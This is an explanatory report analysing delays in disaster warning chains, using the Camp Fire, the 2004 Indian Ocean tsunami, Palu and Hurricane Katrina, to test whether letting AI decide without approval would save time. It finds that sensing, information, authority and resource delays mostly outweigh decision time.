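# Where time is lost in disaster response, and what that implies for giving AI the authority to act

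## What has to happen between the first sign of a disaster and people reaching safety?

Disaster response means protecting, rescuing and supplying people when a hazard such as a flood, earthquake, wildfire or epidemic strikes or is about to strike. Most hazards give some sign before they do their worst harm. The ground shakes before a tsunami comes ashore, and a river rises upstream before it floods the town below. Governments run warning systems to turn these signs into action. These systems depend on scientists, dam operators, police, mayors, broadcasters and residents, who seldom work together at other times.

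People also cite disasters as a case where humans react too slowly and artificial intelligence (AI) should have the power to act without anyone's approval. Whether a faster decision would save lives depends on how much of the available time is spent on the decision and how much on the steps before and after it.

### The warning chain

Six steps separate the first sign of a disaster from safety. An instrument or a person senses the hazard. Someone interprets the signs to work out what is coming, where and how soon. An official decides whether to act. The warning goes out and reaches people. They respond, at first mostly by checking the warning and getting ready. Finally, they move to safety.

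*Modeling of multi-hazard warning dissemination time distributions* (Siam, Lindell and Wang, 2024) describes the steps in responding to a tsunami that starts across an ocean. The National Tsunami Warning Center, a US federal office, detects the first signs and projects which coasts are exposed. State and local emergency managers use the projection to judge the danger in their area and choose a protective action, meaning what they will ask people to do, such as leave, climb to high ground or shelter. They then issue the warning, and residents prepare and go.

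The times add up:

*total time = sensing + interpreting + deciding + sending + public response + movement*

People are safe only if the total time is shorter than the lead time, which is the time between the first usable sign of a hazard and its arrival. Lead time starts running when the sign exists, whether or not anyone has noticed it, so an hour in which nobody looks at the river gauge uses up an hour of lead time.

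Researchers divide the time between the first sign of a disaster and safety in different ways. *A Guide to Public Alerts and Warnings for Dam and Levee Emergencies* (Mileti and Sorensen, 2015) uses three periods: from detection to the first warning, from the first warning to people receiving it, and from receipt to the start of protective action. *Modeling Emergency Warning Systems for Disaster Reduction* (Sorensen, 2015) counts carrying out the action as a fourth stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a version for wildfires in 2025 that separately counts the time an evacuation request takes to travel from the fire commander to the agency responsible for the evacuation. NIST compares the total time with the time before fire reaches the community and its roads. If the total is longer, evacuating the whole community would expose people to the fire, so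 planners need an alternative such as refuge areas inside the town.

The NIST sum is a minimum, because it counts only the time until the first notice goes out. Reaching everyone takes longer, and nobody has measured well how much longer. Siam and colleagues describe research on the question as sparse and use a simulation instead. In their model of a fast-developing hazard, official channels needed 180 minutes to warn 92% of residents, while word of mouth reached 90% in 13 minutes. For a slow-developing hazard, word of mouth took 1,118 minutes. These figures depend on assumptions about who believes a warning and who passes it on, so at best they show the rough scale of the delay. Still, they suggest that getting a warning to people could take far longer than deciding to send it.

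Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Tsunami preparedness and resilience*, point out that when people near the shore treat long, strong shaking as their warning, they don't have to wait for officials to decide or to spread the word, so only preparation and travel take time. On the coast of the US Pacific Northwest, the first wave from a large local earthquake would arrive within 20 to 40 minutes. In a walking drill in Newport, Oregon, participants took 10 minutes on average to reach safe ground, and almost all arrived within 25. If the wave came after 20 minutes, the slowest of them would be too late even if they had left immediately.

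The steps also affect one another. Chen and colleagues note that people do less before leaving if they think they have little time, which shortens the whole process. A late start can lengthen it, because fewer roads may still be open. During the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise, California, in 2018, fire had closed two of the four southbound roads out of town a little over three hours after the first report. Two hours later, it had closed three of them.

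### How much time different hazards give

According to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *Overview of Hawaiis Hazards* (2019), the first wave of a local tsunami arrives within minutes to an hour. A distant tsunami, usually from a source more than 600 miles away, takes more than three hours. A hurricane that crosses 140° longitude is about five days from possible impact. NIST says a wildfire can reach a community "minutes or hours" after ignition, and stresses that there is no minimum interval. The entries below for earthquake shaking and epidemics are order-of-magnitude estimates.

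| Hazard | First usable sign | Typical lead time | What people can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake shaking | Weaker seismic waves that travel ahead of the strong ones | Seconds | Drop and take cover |
| Nearby tsunami | Long, strong shaking | Minutes, up to about an hour | Walk to high ground |
| Wildfire | Smoke or flame at the ignition point | Minutes to hours | Drive out, or reach a refuge |
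| Distant tsunami | Seismographs record a large undersea earthquake | More than three hours | Leave the coast on official orders |
| Hurricane | A storm on a track toward land | Several days | Evacuate a whole region |
| Epidemic | An unusual cluster of cases | Weeks | Test, isolate, vaccinate |

If an official takes 30 minutes to decide, the lead time for an earthquake is already gone, which is why earthquake early warning runs automatically. The same delay could use up all the lead time for a nearby tsunami, but it takes at most a sixth of the lead time for a distant tsunami and less than 0.5% of the lead time for a hurricane.

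### Kinds of delay

The length of a delay does not show what caused it. In 2005 a tank car leaked chlorine in Graniteville, South Carolina. Siam and colleagues record that a warning went out over the Emergency Alert System, the US broadcast warning network, at 5:09 a.m., 2 hours and 29 minutes after the breach. Perhaps nobody had identified the gas for much of that time. Perhaps the people who had identified it could not reach those who issue alerts, or an official was waiting for approval. These causes need different remedies, so it helps to name them separately.

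Sensing delay is time lost because nobody has yet observed or correctly identified the hazard. Information delay is time lost because someone knows about the hazard but the person who must act does not. Authority delay is time lost because it is unclear who may act, or because the person who may act hesitates or waits for approval. Information delay and authority delay together make up coordination delay. Resource delay is time lost because vehicles, staff, tests, money or supplies are missing or in the wrong place. Milling is what members of the public do between receiving a warning and acting on it, such as checking the warning, talking to others and gathering family. According to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), there is almost always some gap between warning and action.

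Early in the Camp Fire, the decision to evacuate took little time compared with the delay before it. Wind carried embers ahead of the main fire and started new fires in Concow, a rural community between the origin and Paradise. The commander learned from emergency calls at about 7:30 that fire had reached Concow, and requested an evacuation seven minutes later, at 7:37. By 7:45, 80 minutes after the first report of the fire, notices were going out as the flames arrived. Deciding faster after the calls could have saved very few of those 80 minutes, but a commander might have saved more by ordering people out earlier, based on the expected spread alone.

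Reaction time is the time a person or machine needs to choose an action once the relevant information is available. Timing alone can't distinguish it from authority delay, because in both cases an official has the forecast and no order has gone out. A mayor who is still working out which streets will flood is using reaction time, while one who already knows but is waiting for the governor to call back is in authority delay. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a much faster thinker in the same post, with the same powers, would have issued the order sooner. If so, the lost time was reaction time.

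Mileti and Sorensen's checklist for emergency managers suggests where authority delay comes from. They advise communities to clearly assign the job of warning, make sure the people assigned have the legal power to do it, name a stand-in, and keep the number of people in the decision small. They also describe managers who hold warnings back for fear of causing panic or raising a false alarm, fears they regard as largely mistaken. Decisions are slower at night, and sometimes when a flood is approaching from upstream but the weather in town is dry. Faster calculation would not give anyone the legal power to issue a warning. A government could grant that power to a deputy, or in principle to a machine, but it would have to do so beforehand.

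Some reaction time is well spent on deciding how to warn people. In Medical Xpress' *As hazard warnings increase, experts urge better decisions on who and when* (2016), the geographer Thomas Cova divides this decision into whom to warn, what to tell them to do and when. Officials can get two right and still fail, for instance by sending the right instruction at the right time to the wrong neighbourhood.

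### How fast experts decide

The classic measurement of reaction time in emergencies comes from firefighting. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers from fire departments in Ohio and Indianapolis, with an average of 23 years of experience. They asked for incidents that were unusual or had tested the officer's command. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then rebuilt the timeline and asked about every decision point, meaning a moment when the commander could have acted differently. The 32 incidents contained 156 decision points.

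The officers estimated that they made 78% of these decisions in less than a minute, many of them in under 30 seconds, and about another 10% in one to two minutes. They could decide quickly because, at 127 of the 156 decision points, the commander recognized a familiar type of situation and knew what it called for without comparing options. One officer was spraying what seemed to be the source of a house fire when he noticed that the water was having little effect and that the room was very hot and oddly quiet. He could not say what was wrong, but he ordered his crew out. The source was actually in the basement, and the floor collapsed within a minute.

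The officers gave these times from memory, in some cases for fires more than five years earlier, and the researchers coded answers such as "immediately" as under a minute. The study examined how officers made decisions rather than how good the decisions were, and it found errors of judgment in some incidents. It is therefore good evidence that experienced commanders act quickly on what they see, but weaker evidence of exactly how quickly they act or whether they decide well.

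Nearly all the slow decisions came from a single event, a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for almost a week. Several departments were involved, at first nobody was clearly in command, and officers reached many of their decisions in consultation over several hours. Besides the problem of authority, two other differences may have slowed these decisions. The local firefighters had never faced anything like this fire, so they couldn't recognise it as a familiar type. They were also mostly under less pressure. The researchers placed 19 of the 22 decisions there in the lower half of their urgency scale, so some may have taken hours because the officers had time.

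A fire commander can also see the hazard directly and already has the authority to act on it. A county official deciding at night whether to evacuate a town based on a forecast may have neither advantage. Klein and colleagues measured how short reaction time can be once the information and the authority are in place.

### The critical path

Adding up the time each step takes gives the total when each step has to wait for the one before, but in practice some run in parallel. The total then depends only on the critical path, the slowest sequence of steps that must follow one another. Speeding up a step saves no time if another step running in parallel finishes later.

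During the Camp Fire, according to NIST, staff at a skilled nursing facility in the centre of Paradise first asked for help with evacuation at 10:30. A dozen ambulances came from two hours away, and the patients left between 14:00 and 15:00, as the building was reportedly catching fire. NIST presumes that both the shortage of transport and responders' other priorities contributed to the wait. Getting the patients ready sooner would not have made the ambulances arrive sooner. At an assisted living facility on the town's eastern edge, responders used whatever vehicles were at hand, many of them their own. They had all 140 residents and staff out by 9:00, less than half an hour after police asked for more support.

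In a hypothetical flood, water reaches a river town 205 minutes after a gauge upstream first shows the rise. Noticing the reading takes 10 minutes, interpreting it 15, deciding what to do 30 and sending the warning 20. A typical household then spends 120 minutes checking the warning, collecting the children and packing, and 45 minutes driving out. The total is 240 minutes, so the household reaches safety 35 minutes after the water reaches the town.

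If a machine that decides instantly replaces the official, the total falls to 210 minutes, and the household is still five minutes late. If the decision still takes 30 minutes but the public's response is a third shorter, the total falls to 200 minutes, and the household has five minutes to spare. With a 30-minute decision, cutting the response by a third saves more time than removing the decision only if the response takes longer than 90 minutes. In a town where people leave within an hour, the instant decision would save more time.

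The same town has a nursing home. Its ambulances take 150 minutes to arrive after someone calls them, and loading the patients and driving out takes another 40. If no one calls them until the evacuation decision at minute 55, the patients reach safety at minute 245. Faster packing by households would not get the patients out sooner, nor would faster preparation by the staff, who have everyone ready long before the ambulances come. An instant decision would get the patients out at minute 215, which is still ten minutes too late. Calling the ambulances at minute 10, when someone first reads the gauge and before anyone has decided to evacuate, would get them out at minute 200.

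## Why did hours of travel time not save people from the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami?

On 26 December 2004, an earthquake off northern Sumatra, Indonesia, set off a tsunami that killed about 228,000 people around the Indian Ocean. The waves reached the nearest coasts in about 15 minutes. They took nearly two hours to reach Sri Lanka, India and Thailand, more than three to reach the Maldives and about nine to reach Kenya. Hardly anyone in the worst-hit countries received a warning, even where there was plenty of time to walk inland.

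### The clock in Hawaii

In 2004 the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii was the only organisation that watched for tsunamis across a whole ocean. It is part of NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, which published a timeline of what the centre's staff did (NOAA, 2004). The times below are in Hawaii time, where it was the afternoon of 25 December. NOAA had not yet verified when waves struck most coasts. *Tide gauge observations of the Indian Ocean tsunami, December 26, 2004* (Merrifield, Firing and colleagues, 2005) is the source of the times for the earthquake, the Cocos Islands and Malé, the capital of the Maldives.

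| Hawaii time | Minutes after the earthquake | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:59 p.m. | 0 | Earthquake |
| 3:07 | 8 | Seismic signals set off the alarm at the centre |
| 3:14 | 15 | First bulletin: no threat to Pacific coasts |
| 3:15 | 16 | Waves strike northern Sumatra and the Nicobar Islands |
| 4:04 | 65 | Second bulletin: magnitude 8.5, tsunami possible near the epicentre |
| 4:45 | 106 | Waves strike Sri Lanka, India and Thailand |
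| 5:17 | 138 | Wave passes the tide gauge at the Cocos Islands |
| 6:16 | 197 | Wave reaches Malé |
| 7:12 | 253 | Reuters posts a story reporting 150 casualties in Sri Lanka |
| 7:25 | 266 | The Cocos reading reaches the centre |
| 10:15 | 436 | Conference call with US embassies in Madagascar and Mauritius |

By the time of that call the waves had already crossed Mauritius.

Two failures kept the hours of travel time from saving people, though people often describe them as a single failure to pass on a warning. Fixing either one alone would have saved few people.

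### The centre had detected an earthquake, not a tsunami

The staff sent their first bulletin seven minutes after the alarm. They estimated the magnitude at about 8.0, as did several other observatories. The true magnitude was about 9.0, which means the earthquake released roughly 32 times as much energy as they had estimated. Fifty minutes after the bulletin, they raised their estimate to 8.5, using seismic energy that arrived after the first signals. Harvard's estimate of 8.9 came at 7:25.

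A correct magnitude would have given the centre reason to suspect a dangerous wave but not proof of one, because many large undersea earthquakes do not produce one. In the Pacific, the centre checks for a wave with tide gauges and deep-water buoys. The Los Angeles Times' *Across the Globe, a Warning Sounded* describes a 2002 case in which a magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck Alaska's Aleutian Islands. The instruments showed that the wave would be about an inch high at Hawaii, so officials did not order the coastal evacuation that would once have been routine.

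The centre had access to one gauge in the Indian Ocean, at the Cocos Islands, and received its reading more than two hours after the wave had passed. Most gauges in the region transmitted once an hour. Merrifield and colleagues argue that even at that rate the Cocos gauge could have given the Maldives and places farther west some warning. The Maldives would have had little time, because the wave reached Malé 59 minutes after Cocos, and waiting for the next hourly transmission could have used up all of that time. The Cocos gauge could not have helped Sri Lanka's east coast, India or Thailand, because the waves struck them half an hour before they reached the gauge. A gauge at Belawan in north-east Sumatra recorded the tsunami at 3:40, about an hour before it reached those coasts, but the centre did not receive the data.

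The centre's director, Charles McCreery, told the Associated Press in an interview carried by Fox News that his staff learned of the tsunami from internet news reports, hours after it had struck. "We didn't know anything even after the waves hit Thailand," he said.

Staff at the centre could have issued a warning on suspicion alone, but they had nobody to send it to. *The Indian Ocean Tsunami of 2004*, by Senesac and Romano, reports that the centre's policy in the Pacific was to prefer unnecessary warnings to missed ones. If the centre had also been responsible for the Indian Ocean, it might well have sent a warning at 4:04, or even at 3:14 if the first magnitude estimate had been higher.

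### Nobody was in place to receive a warning

Indonesia and Australia belonged to the Pacific system and received the bulletins, but India, Sri Lanka and the Maldives did not. McCreery told the Los Angeles Times that the centre had no contact details for anyone in the region. At about 4:30 the centre's staff rang the Australian weather bureau, found the line busy, and tried the country's emergency agency instead. At about 9:00, more than four hours after the waves struck Sri Lanka, a Sri Lankan navy commander rang the centre to ask whether aftershocks might cause more waves.

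The timeline only partly supports Senesac and Romano's claim that the centre and the US State Department alerted East African nations "well in advance", possibly saving thousands of lives. When the embassy call began, waves were already reaching the northernmost part of Africa's east coast. Kenya still had more than an hour and a half before the waves arrived, but NOAA lists only Madagascar and Mauritius on the call.

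Having a contact in each country would not have been enough either. On 28 March 2005, when the whole region was anxious, another earthquake struck off Sumatra. *Ten preliminary lessons of the 28th March 2005 Sumatra great earthquake*, by the Colombo think tank LIRNEasia, reports that the Hawaii centre issued its bulletin 16 minutes after the earthquake, about as fast as in December. Yet Sri Lankan television channels took roughly another hour to broadcast a warning. They had no agreed procedure, and one was waiting for clearance from the Department of Meteorology. The warnings went out around ten minutes before a wave would have arrived. No destructive wave reached Sri Lanka that night, but LIRNEasia reports that some people there and elsewhere died as a result of the warnings. The broadcast times were provisional, but they suggest that even a prompt, correct message from Hawaii in December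 would have reached Sri Lankan households very late, if at all.

### Did Thai officials hold back a warning?

Thailand's national weather department knew about the earthquake in time to act. Two days after the tsunami, the Bangkok newspaper The Nation described a meeting that department officials had held minutes after the earthquake (Rojanaphruk, 2004, *Warning rejected to protect tourism*). It quoted an unnamed participant who said that hotels were almost full and that a needless evacuation could have ruined the department. Another unnamed official gave scientific reasons for not issuing a warning: the Bangkok office had reported a magnitude of 8.1, a 7.6 earthquake off Sumatra in 2002 had not affected Thailand, and the island might shield the coast. The director-general denied that tourism played any part. The Washington Post wrote the day after the article appeared that it could not confirm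 the story.

According to Fox News, the department later conceded that it had known about an hour ahead that a tsunami was possible. It said it could not tell how large the waves would be and was reluctant to warn without knowing, because a warning could hurt tourism and anger the government.

That fear went back to 1998, when Smith Thammasaroj, a former head of the department, warned of a possible tsunami. People in southern Thailand fled to the hills, no wave came, and tourism executives and officials turned against him. He said the staff on duty in 2004 knew what was coming and were afraid of blame. He was hardly a neutral witness, since the government had just put him in charge of its new warning office. He also led the inquiry into the department's conduct, and in The Thaiger's *Tsunami blame report to be buried* he said he would keep the findings secret because relatives of dead tourists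 were suing the government.

There is no public finding, and the evidence fits hesitation better than a plot to suppress a known danger. The officials suspected danger but had no measurement to confirm it, and they had a recent example of how a false alarm could damage a career. This report calls this authority delay, and it reflects the fear of false alarms that Mileti and Sorensen describe among emergency managers. Thinking faster would not have helped the officials much, but a sea-level reading or a rule requiring a warning above a certain earthquake magnitude would have.

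### Coasts minutes from the source

The waves reached northern Sumatra about one minute after the first bulletin from Hawaii. No such message could have helped people there, but those who recognised the earthquake as a warning could save themselves.

On Simeulue, an island off Sumatra close to the epicentre, local officials counted seven tsunami deaths among 78,128 people. *Smong* (McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues, 2006) draws on three visits to measure the waves and interview survivors. Everyone interviewed knew the story of a tsunami in 1907, which islanders call *smong*, and the advice to run to the hills if strong shaking lasts more than about a minute. In the northern village of Langi, people had about eight minutes after the shaking stopped before a wave 10 to 15 metres high flattened every house. None of the roughly 800 residents died.

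On the Sumatran mainland, people in Jantang had about 20 minutes before the tsunami arrived. By some reports, more than half of its roughly 10,000 inhabitants died. The four survivors whom researchers met had not known that an earthquake could cause a tsunami. Many residents mistook the noise from the sea for gunfire between the army and separatist rebels and stayed indoors, as they usually did during fighting.

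The comparison is imperfect, because Simeulue has high ground close to the shore and four interviews are a small sample. McAdoo and colleagues add that people in Jantang might have feared the hills, where rebels were known to hide. But the difference in deaths is enormous, and Simeulue did better with less time. Similarly, a 1930 tsunami in Papua New Guinea, comparable in size to that of 2004, killed only 0.1 to 1% of the coastal population, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Study finds oral traditions effectively warn people about tsunamis and reduce mortality*. The 2004 tsunami killed 10 to 90%, depending on the place. The tsunami expert Simon Day attributes the low death toll in 1930 to stories that the islanders had heard from their elders.

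Local knowledge of this kind depends on feeling the ground move. People in Sri Lanka, the Maldives and Somalia felt no shaking, so they needed a warning message.

Indonesia had a modern warning system by 2018, when the tsunami at Palu, on the island of Sulawesi, showed how little the system could do near the source. The earthquake struck at 18:02. *Lessons Learned from Palu Tsunami* (Kodijat, 2025) reports that a security camera at Wani, along the coast, recorded the wave three and a half minutes later. The national agency issued its first bulletin at 18:07, and the waves hit Palu itself between about 18:10 and 18:13. *Land and Sea Disasters* (Kompas, 2018) reports that the agency had forecast their arrival for 18:22. An early statement from GFZ, a German geoscience centre, judged that the system had worked technically and put 20 minutes between the earthquake and the wave, but the camera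 footage undercuts that timing.

The bulletin may never have reached most people on the beach. According to the BBC's *Indonesia earthquake and tsunami*, the earthquake had cut power and communications, and the coast had no sirens. Critics faulted the agency for lifting the alert about half an hour after the earthquake. Its head replied that the last wave had already come ashore, in which case lifting the alert caused no deaths. The UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR) reports that a study done for it found that many people also did not heed the messages, for social and institutional reasons.

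Palu is the strongest case here for faster machines. A bulletin at the moment of the earthquake would have given people in the city 8 to 11 minutes instead of 3 to 6. But they would have needed a way to receive it, and a forecast based on the earthquake alone would have been unreliable because an undersea landslide helped cause the wave. People who moved as soon as the shaking stopped would have gained nearly as much time without any equipment.

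### The system built since 2004

Australia, India and Indonesia now each run a centre that analyses earthquakes for the whole Indian Ocean. The centres aim to issue an earthquake bulletin within 10 minutes and a forecast of which coasts are under threat within 20 (Padmanabham and Greenwood, 2025, *Introduction to TSP Services and Products*). The forecast gives arrival times and wave heights for 581 coastal zones. Staff then confirm or correct it using sea-level readings.

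The centres come close to the first target. *ICG/IOTWMS Tsunami Watch Operations status and plans* (Padmanabham and Al-Ismaili, 2025) reports average times of 9.2 minutes for Indonesia, 9.6 for Australia and 10.3 for India, for earthquakes of magnitude 6.8 or more between February 2024 and February 2025. That is only about five minutes faster than Hawaii in 2004. The larger gain is in the threat forecasts that follow. If the centres met the 20-minute target for these in a repeat of 2004, Sri Lanka, India and Thailand would have a forecast for their own coasts 86 minutes before the waves arrived. There were no threat forecast times to report for 2024–25, because the only large Indian Ocean earthquake in the reporting period was too small to count.

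The three centres advise national authorities, which alone may warn the public. The *2024 Capacity Assessment of Tsunami Preparedness in the Indian Ocean* (2024), a survey by UNESCO's oceanographic commission (UNESCO-IOC), found that all 22 responding countries could receive the forecasts and warn their coasts. In two of them, the responsible office worked only in the daytime on weekdays, so it would have been closed when the 2004 tsunami struck on a Sunday. Eight countries shared all their sea-level data in real time, and nine had evacuation signs. Governments reported on themselves, so they may have overstated their preparedness.

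Six tsunamis have killed people around the Indian Ocean since 2004, and all six struck Indonesia, close to where they began. No large tsunami has yet crossed the ocean and tested the warning system at the distances where it can help most. *Status and Plans of Tsunami Watch Operations in the ICG/IOTWMS* (Padmanabham and Al-Ismaili, 2026) reports that Indonesia is trying out AI to process earthquake signals. This could shorten the first ten minutes, but it would not solve the problem of offices being unstaffed on a Sunday.

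The Pacific system had a large test on 29 July 2025, when a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Kamchatka in the Russian Far East. Australian staff monitored the event for 13.5 hours. Conflicting messages from the Hawaii centre made it harder for them to inform the public, according to the *Working Group 2 on Tsunami Warning, Detection and Dissemination Meeting Report* (2025) from ICG/IOTWMS, which coordinates the Indian Ocean system. Australians had two official sources that disagreed. This differed from 2004, when the countries at risk had no official source to listen to.

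### How the time was lost in 2004

The timeline gives a rough breakdown of the lead time in minutes. This breakdown counts sensing delay as ending at 4:04, when the Hawaii centre first told anyone that a tsunami was possible.

| Coast | Lead time | Sensing delay | Information delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Sumatra | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Sri Lanka, India, Thailand | 106 | 65 | 41 |
| Maldives (Malé) | 197 | 65 | 132 |
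| Kenya (Lamu) | 537 | 65 | At least 356 |

The Kenyan figure runs to about 10:00, when the centre told the State Department that eastern Africa was at risk.

The boundary between sensing delay and information delay is debatable. People in northern Sumatra and the Nicobar Islands saw the waves at about 3:15. If those sightings count as sensing the tsunami, sensing delay on the distant coasts shrinks to 16 minutes and information delay grows by 49 minutes. The Nicobars belong to India, so by this count some people in India knew of the tsunami an hour and a half before it struck the mainland.

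Authority delay is well documented only in Thailand, where it lasted up to an hour. It overlapped with the other delays, so it should not be added to them. A shortage of resources, specifically gauges and sirens, caused much of the remaining delay. NOAA notes that people had been asking for a warning programme outside the Pacific since 1985, with little result.

Reaction time accounts for at most the seven minutes between the alarm and the first bulletin. If a machine had written the same bulletin instantly, Pacific countries would have been told they were safe at 3:07 instead of 3:14. If it had also got the magnitude right, it could have raised the possibility of an Indian Ocean tsunami almost an hour before the staff did. That hour would have come from better sensing rather than a faster decision, and India, Sri Lanka and the Maldives would still not have been on the mailing list.

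## Why did accurate forecasts of Hurricane Katrina not get everyone out of New Orleans?

Hurricane Katrina came ashore in Louisiana at 6:10 a.m. on Monday, 29 August 2005, and within a day or so floodwater covered about 80% of New Orleans. Unlike most of the countries hit by the Indian Ocean tsunami eight months earlier, New Orleans had warning. Forecasters had predicted more than two days ahead that the storm would hit the area, and about a million people left the region in time, but more than 70,000 stayed in the city.

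*Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Katrina* (Knabb, Rhome and Brown, 2023) gives the official death toll as 1,392, replacing earlier estimates of more than 1,800. The storm killed 520 people directly, 341 of them in Louisiana and most of the others in Mississippi. Another 565 died indirectly, more than half of them from heart and circulatory causes. The remaining 307 deaths have no identified cause.

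### The forecasts and the orders

From 4 p.m. on Friday, every official forecast showed Katrina crossing the coast of Mississippi or south-eastern Louisiana. The forecast made 48 hours ahead misplaced the storm's centre by 64 miles, and the one made 24 hours ahead by 28 miles. Both errors were less than half the average for the previous ten years.

The times below come mainly from *Hurricane Katrina*, a timeline in the US Senate inquiry's report. Louisiana calls its counties parishes.

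| Local time | Hours before landfall | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 4 p.m. | 62 | Forecast track moves 170 miles west, to the Mississippi coast |
| Friday, 10 p.m. | 56 | Forecast track moves again, to just east of New Orleans |
| Saturday, 4 a.m. | 50 | Forecast predicts a direct hit on New Orleans |
| Saturday, 9 a.m. | 45 | Evacuation of the coastal parishes begins |
| Saturday, 1 p.m. | 41 | Mayor Ray Nagin announces a voluntary evacuation of New Orleans |
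| Saturday, 4 p.m. | 38 | Police turn all lanes of the main highways outbound |
| Sunday, 9:30 a.m. | 21 | Nagin orders a mandatory evacuation |
| Sunday, 5 p.m. | 13 | Outbound lanes close as the wind rises |
| Monday, 6:10 a.m. | 0 | Landfall |

*A Failure of Initiative*, the report of the House of Representatives' own inquiry, blames Nagin and the governor, Kathleen Blanco, for ordering a mandatory evacuation at about 11 a.m., only 19 hours before landfall, when they had adequate warning at 56 hours. The evacuation plan never called for New Orleans to leave at 56 hours, though, so the 37-hour gap overstates how late the order was.

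### How long it takes to empty the city

Planners use a clearance time, which is how long it takes everyone who is leaving to get out of the danger area. For Alabama's two coastal counties, the official estimate was 22 to 24 hours, and the state allowed 26 to 28 because the estimate was out of date. New Orleans is harder to clear because its residents have to drive 45 to 80 miles to safety and have only two or three ways out.

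In *Written Testimony of Johnny B. Bradberry*, Louisiana's transport secretary recalls that hundreds of thousands of vehicles jammed the interstate highways during Hurricane Georges in 1998. Before Hurricane Ivan in 2004, evacuees sat in delays of 12 to 15 hours. The state then rewrote its plan. According to *Pre-Storm Evacuations*, a chapter of the Senate report, the new version had coastal parishes start evacuating 50 hours before landfall, while New Orleans and neighbouring Jefferson Parish waited until about 30 hours before. If the city had gone first, its traffic would have trapped people farther south.

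Under that schedule, New Orleans residents were due to start leaving at about midnight on Saturday. The call for voluntary evacuation came 11 hours before that, and the mandatory order came about nine hours after it.

The traffic plan worked. Outbound lanes ran for 25 hours, the worst delays lasted two to three hours, and no vehicles were queuing to leave when police ended the operation on Sunday afternoon. Traffic was not holding back people who still had a car and fuel and wanted to go, so keeping the road open a few more hours would have done little for those who remained. An earlier evacuation order could have helped only by persuading more people to leave or by giving officials more time to find transport.

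### Why the mandatory order took until Sunday

Nagin told his staff to start work on a mandatory evacuation order at noon on Saturday, and they took until 9:30 the next morning. New Orleans had never issued such an order and had no draft ready. Staff had to settle who would be exempt, and their first list covered essential city workers, utilities, hospitals and hotels. They added nursing homes, then removed them on the advice of Terry Ebbert, the city's homeland security director. They also had to work out how to enforce the order and what transport they could offer. According to news reports on Saturday afternoon, Nagin was asking the city's lawyers whether the city would be liable for the revenue that businesses lost.

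Other parishes worried about cost too. The emergency director of St. Bernard Parish told the Senate inquiry that a mandatory order would force three refineries to close. Each needed 8 to 12 hours to shut down, and closing and restarting it cost more than $2 million. He called for people to leave on Friday night and later thought Thursday might have been wiser. But Thursday was sunny, he said, and residents would have thought he was "crying wolf". Forecasters still expected the storm to strike the Florida Panhandle on Thursday, so an order that day would have risked a false alarm. Many Mississippi residents had already left home for two false alarms within about a year.

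It was also unclear who should give the evacuation order and what it meant. State law gave the governor the power to order an evacuation, and an executive order extended that power to the parishes, so Blanco and Nagin could each have acted. President George W. Bush phoned Blanco on Sunday morning to urge a mandatory evacuation. Parishes used at least five terms weaker than "mandatory", including "precautionary" and "highly suggested", and almost no official in the three states intended to remove anyone by force. Blanco maintained that "mandatory" meant no more than telling people to get out.

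The parishes' results are mixed evidence on whether an earlier mandatory order would have gotten more people out. Plaquemines Parish declared a mandatory evacuation at 9 a.m. on Saturday and sent deputies from door to door. Its officials estimated that 93% to 98% of residents left. In Jefferson Parish, where the order was mandatory only along the coast, about 70 to 80% left. But Plaquemines juts into the Gulf of Mexico, and people there may have needed less persuading. In St. Bernard, 92% left after a call that the parish's director described as both mandatory and "strongly recommended". The Senate inquiry concluded that nobody can know what an earlier order in New Orleans would have achieved. An earlier order would probably have helped at least one nursing home, which could find no bus drivers by the time the order came.

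### Who stayed

The city's emergency plan estimated that about 100,000 residents had no transport of their own. The Los Angeles Times' *Scathing Katrina Report* puts the number of people stranded at 74,000. If both figures are right, at least a quarter of the residents without their own transport found another way out.

Many who stayed did have cars. A senior state lawyer estimated that 250,000 vehicles remained in New Orleans, though this is weak evidence about households, since a family with two cars may well leave in one. Reporters also found cars still in the driveways of people who had died. Officials gave reasons why people with cars might stay: older residents had stayed through Hurricanes Betsy in 1965 and Camille in 1969, the storm's turn away from Florida surprised people, and people on fixed incomes had run out of money for petrol because it was the end of the month.

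*A Failure of Initiative* cites a comparison of preliminary death records with census data by the news organisation Knight Ridder. In New Orleans, 62% of the dead were black, compared with 66% of the population, and deaths in poorer neighbourhoods were roughly in proportion to their population. This counts against the view that poverty largely determined who died. Age mattered more, as most of Louisiana's dead were over 60.

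### The buses

The city's transit agency had 372 buses and 650 drivers, and assumed 40 passengers per bus. About 100 drivers volunteered for evacuation duty. With one driver per bus, they could have carried 4,000 people at a time. Moving 100,000 people would have taken each driver 25 trips, which the city could not have completed in a weekend.

New Orleans could have done more to evacuate its residents. The transit agency offered help on Saturday and Sunday, but the city's emergency preparedness director turned it down because he had no shelters outside the city to send people to. On Sunday, buses collected residents but took them only to the Superdome, a stadium the city had opened as a refuge of last resort. Months earlier, the city's health director had drafted evacuation agreements with Amtrak, the transit agency, the school board and two other Louisiana cities. Terry Ebbert, the city's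 homeland security director, halted that work in June, arguing that it was too late to draft plans once the hurricane season had begun. The state's transport department had signed a plan in April that made it responsible for evacuation transport. Its secretary, Johnny Bradberry, admitted to the Senate inquiry that it had "done nothing to fulfill this responsibility".

Officials had anticipated the problem. In 2004 federal, state and local planners held an exercise called Hurricane Pam, in which an imaginary storm put New Orleans under 10 to 20 feet of water. The exercise projected 67,000 deaths and 200,000 to 300,000 people in need of evacuation after landfall. At a follow-up workshop in July 2005, participants discussed a need for at least 600 buses and 1,200 drivers. According to *Post-Landfall Evacuation*, another chapter of the Senate report, the joint plan for this evacuation was less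 than 10% complete the day before Katrina struck. *The New Orleans Scenario*, the chapter on state preparations, concludes that Louisiana could have foreseen that its plans for people without cars were inadequate.

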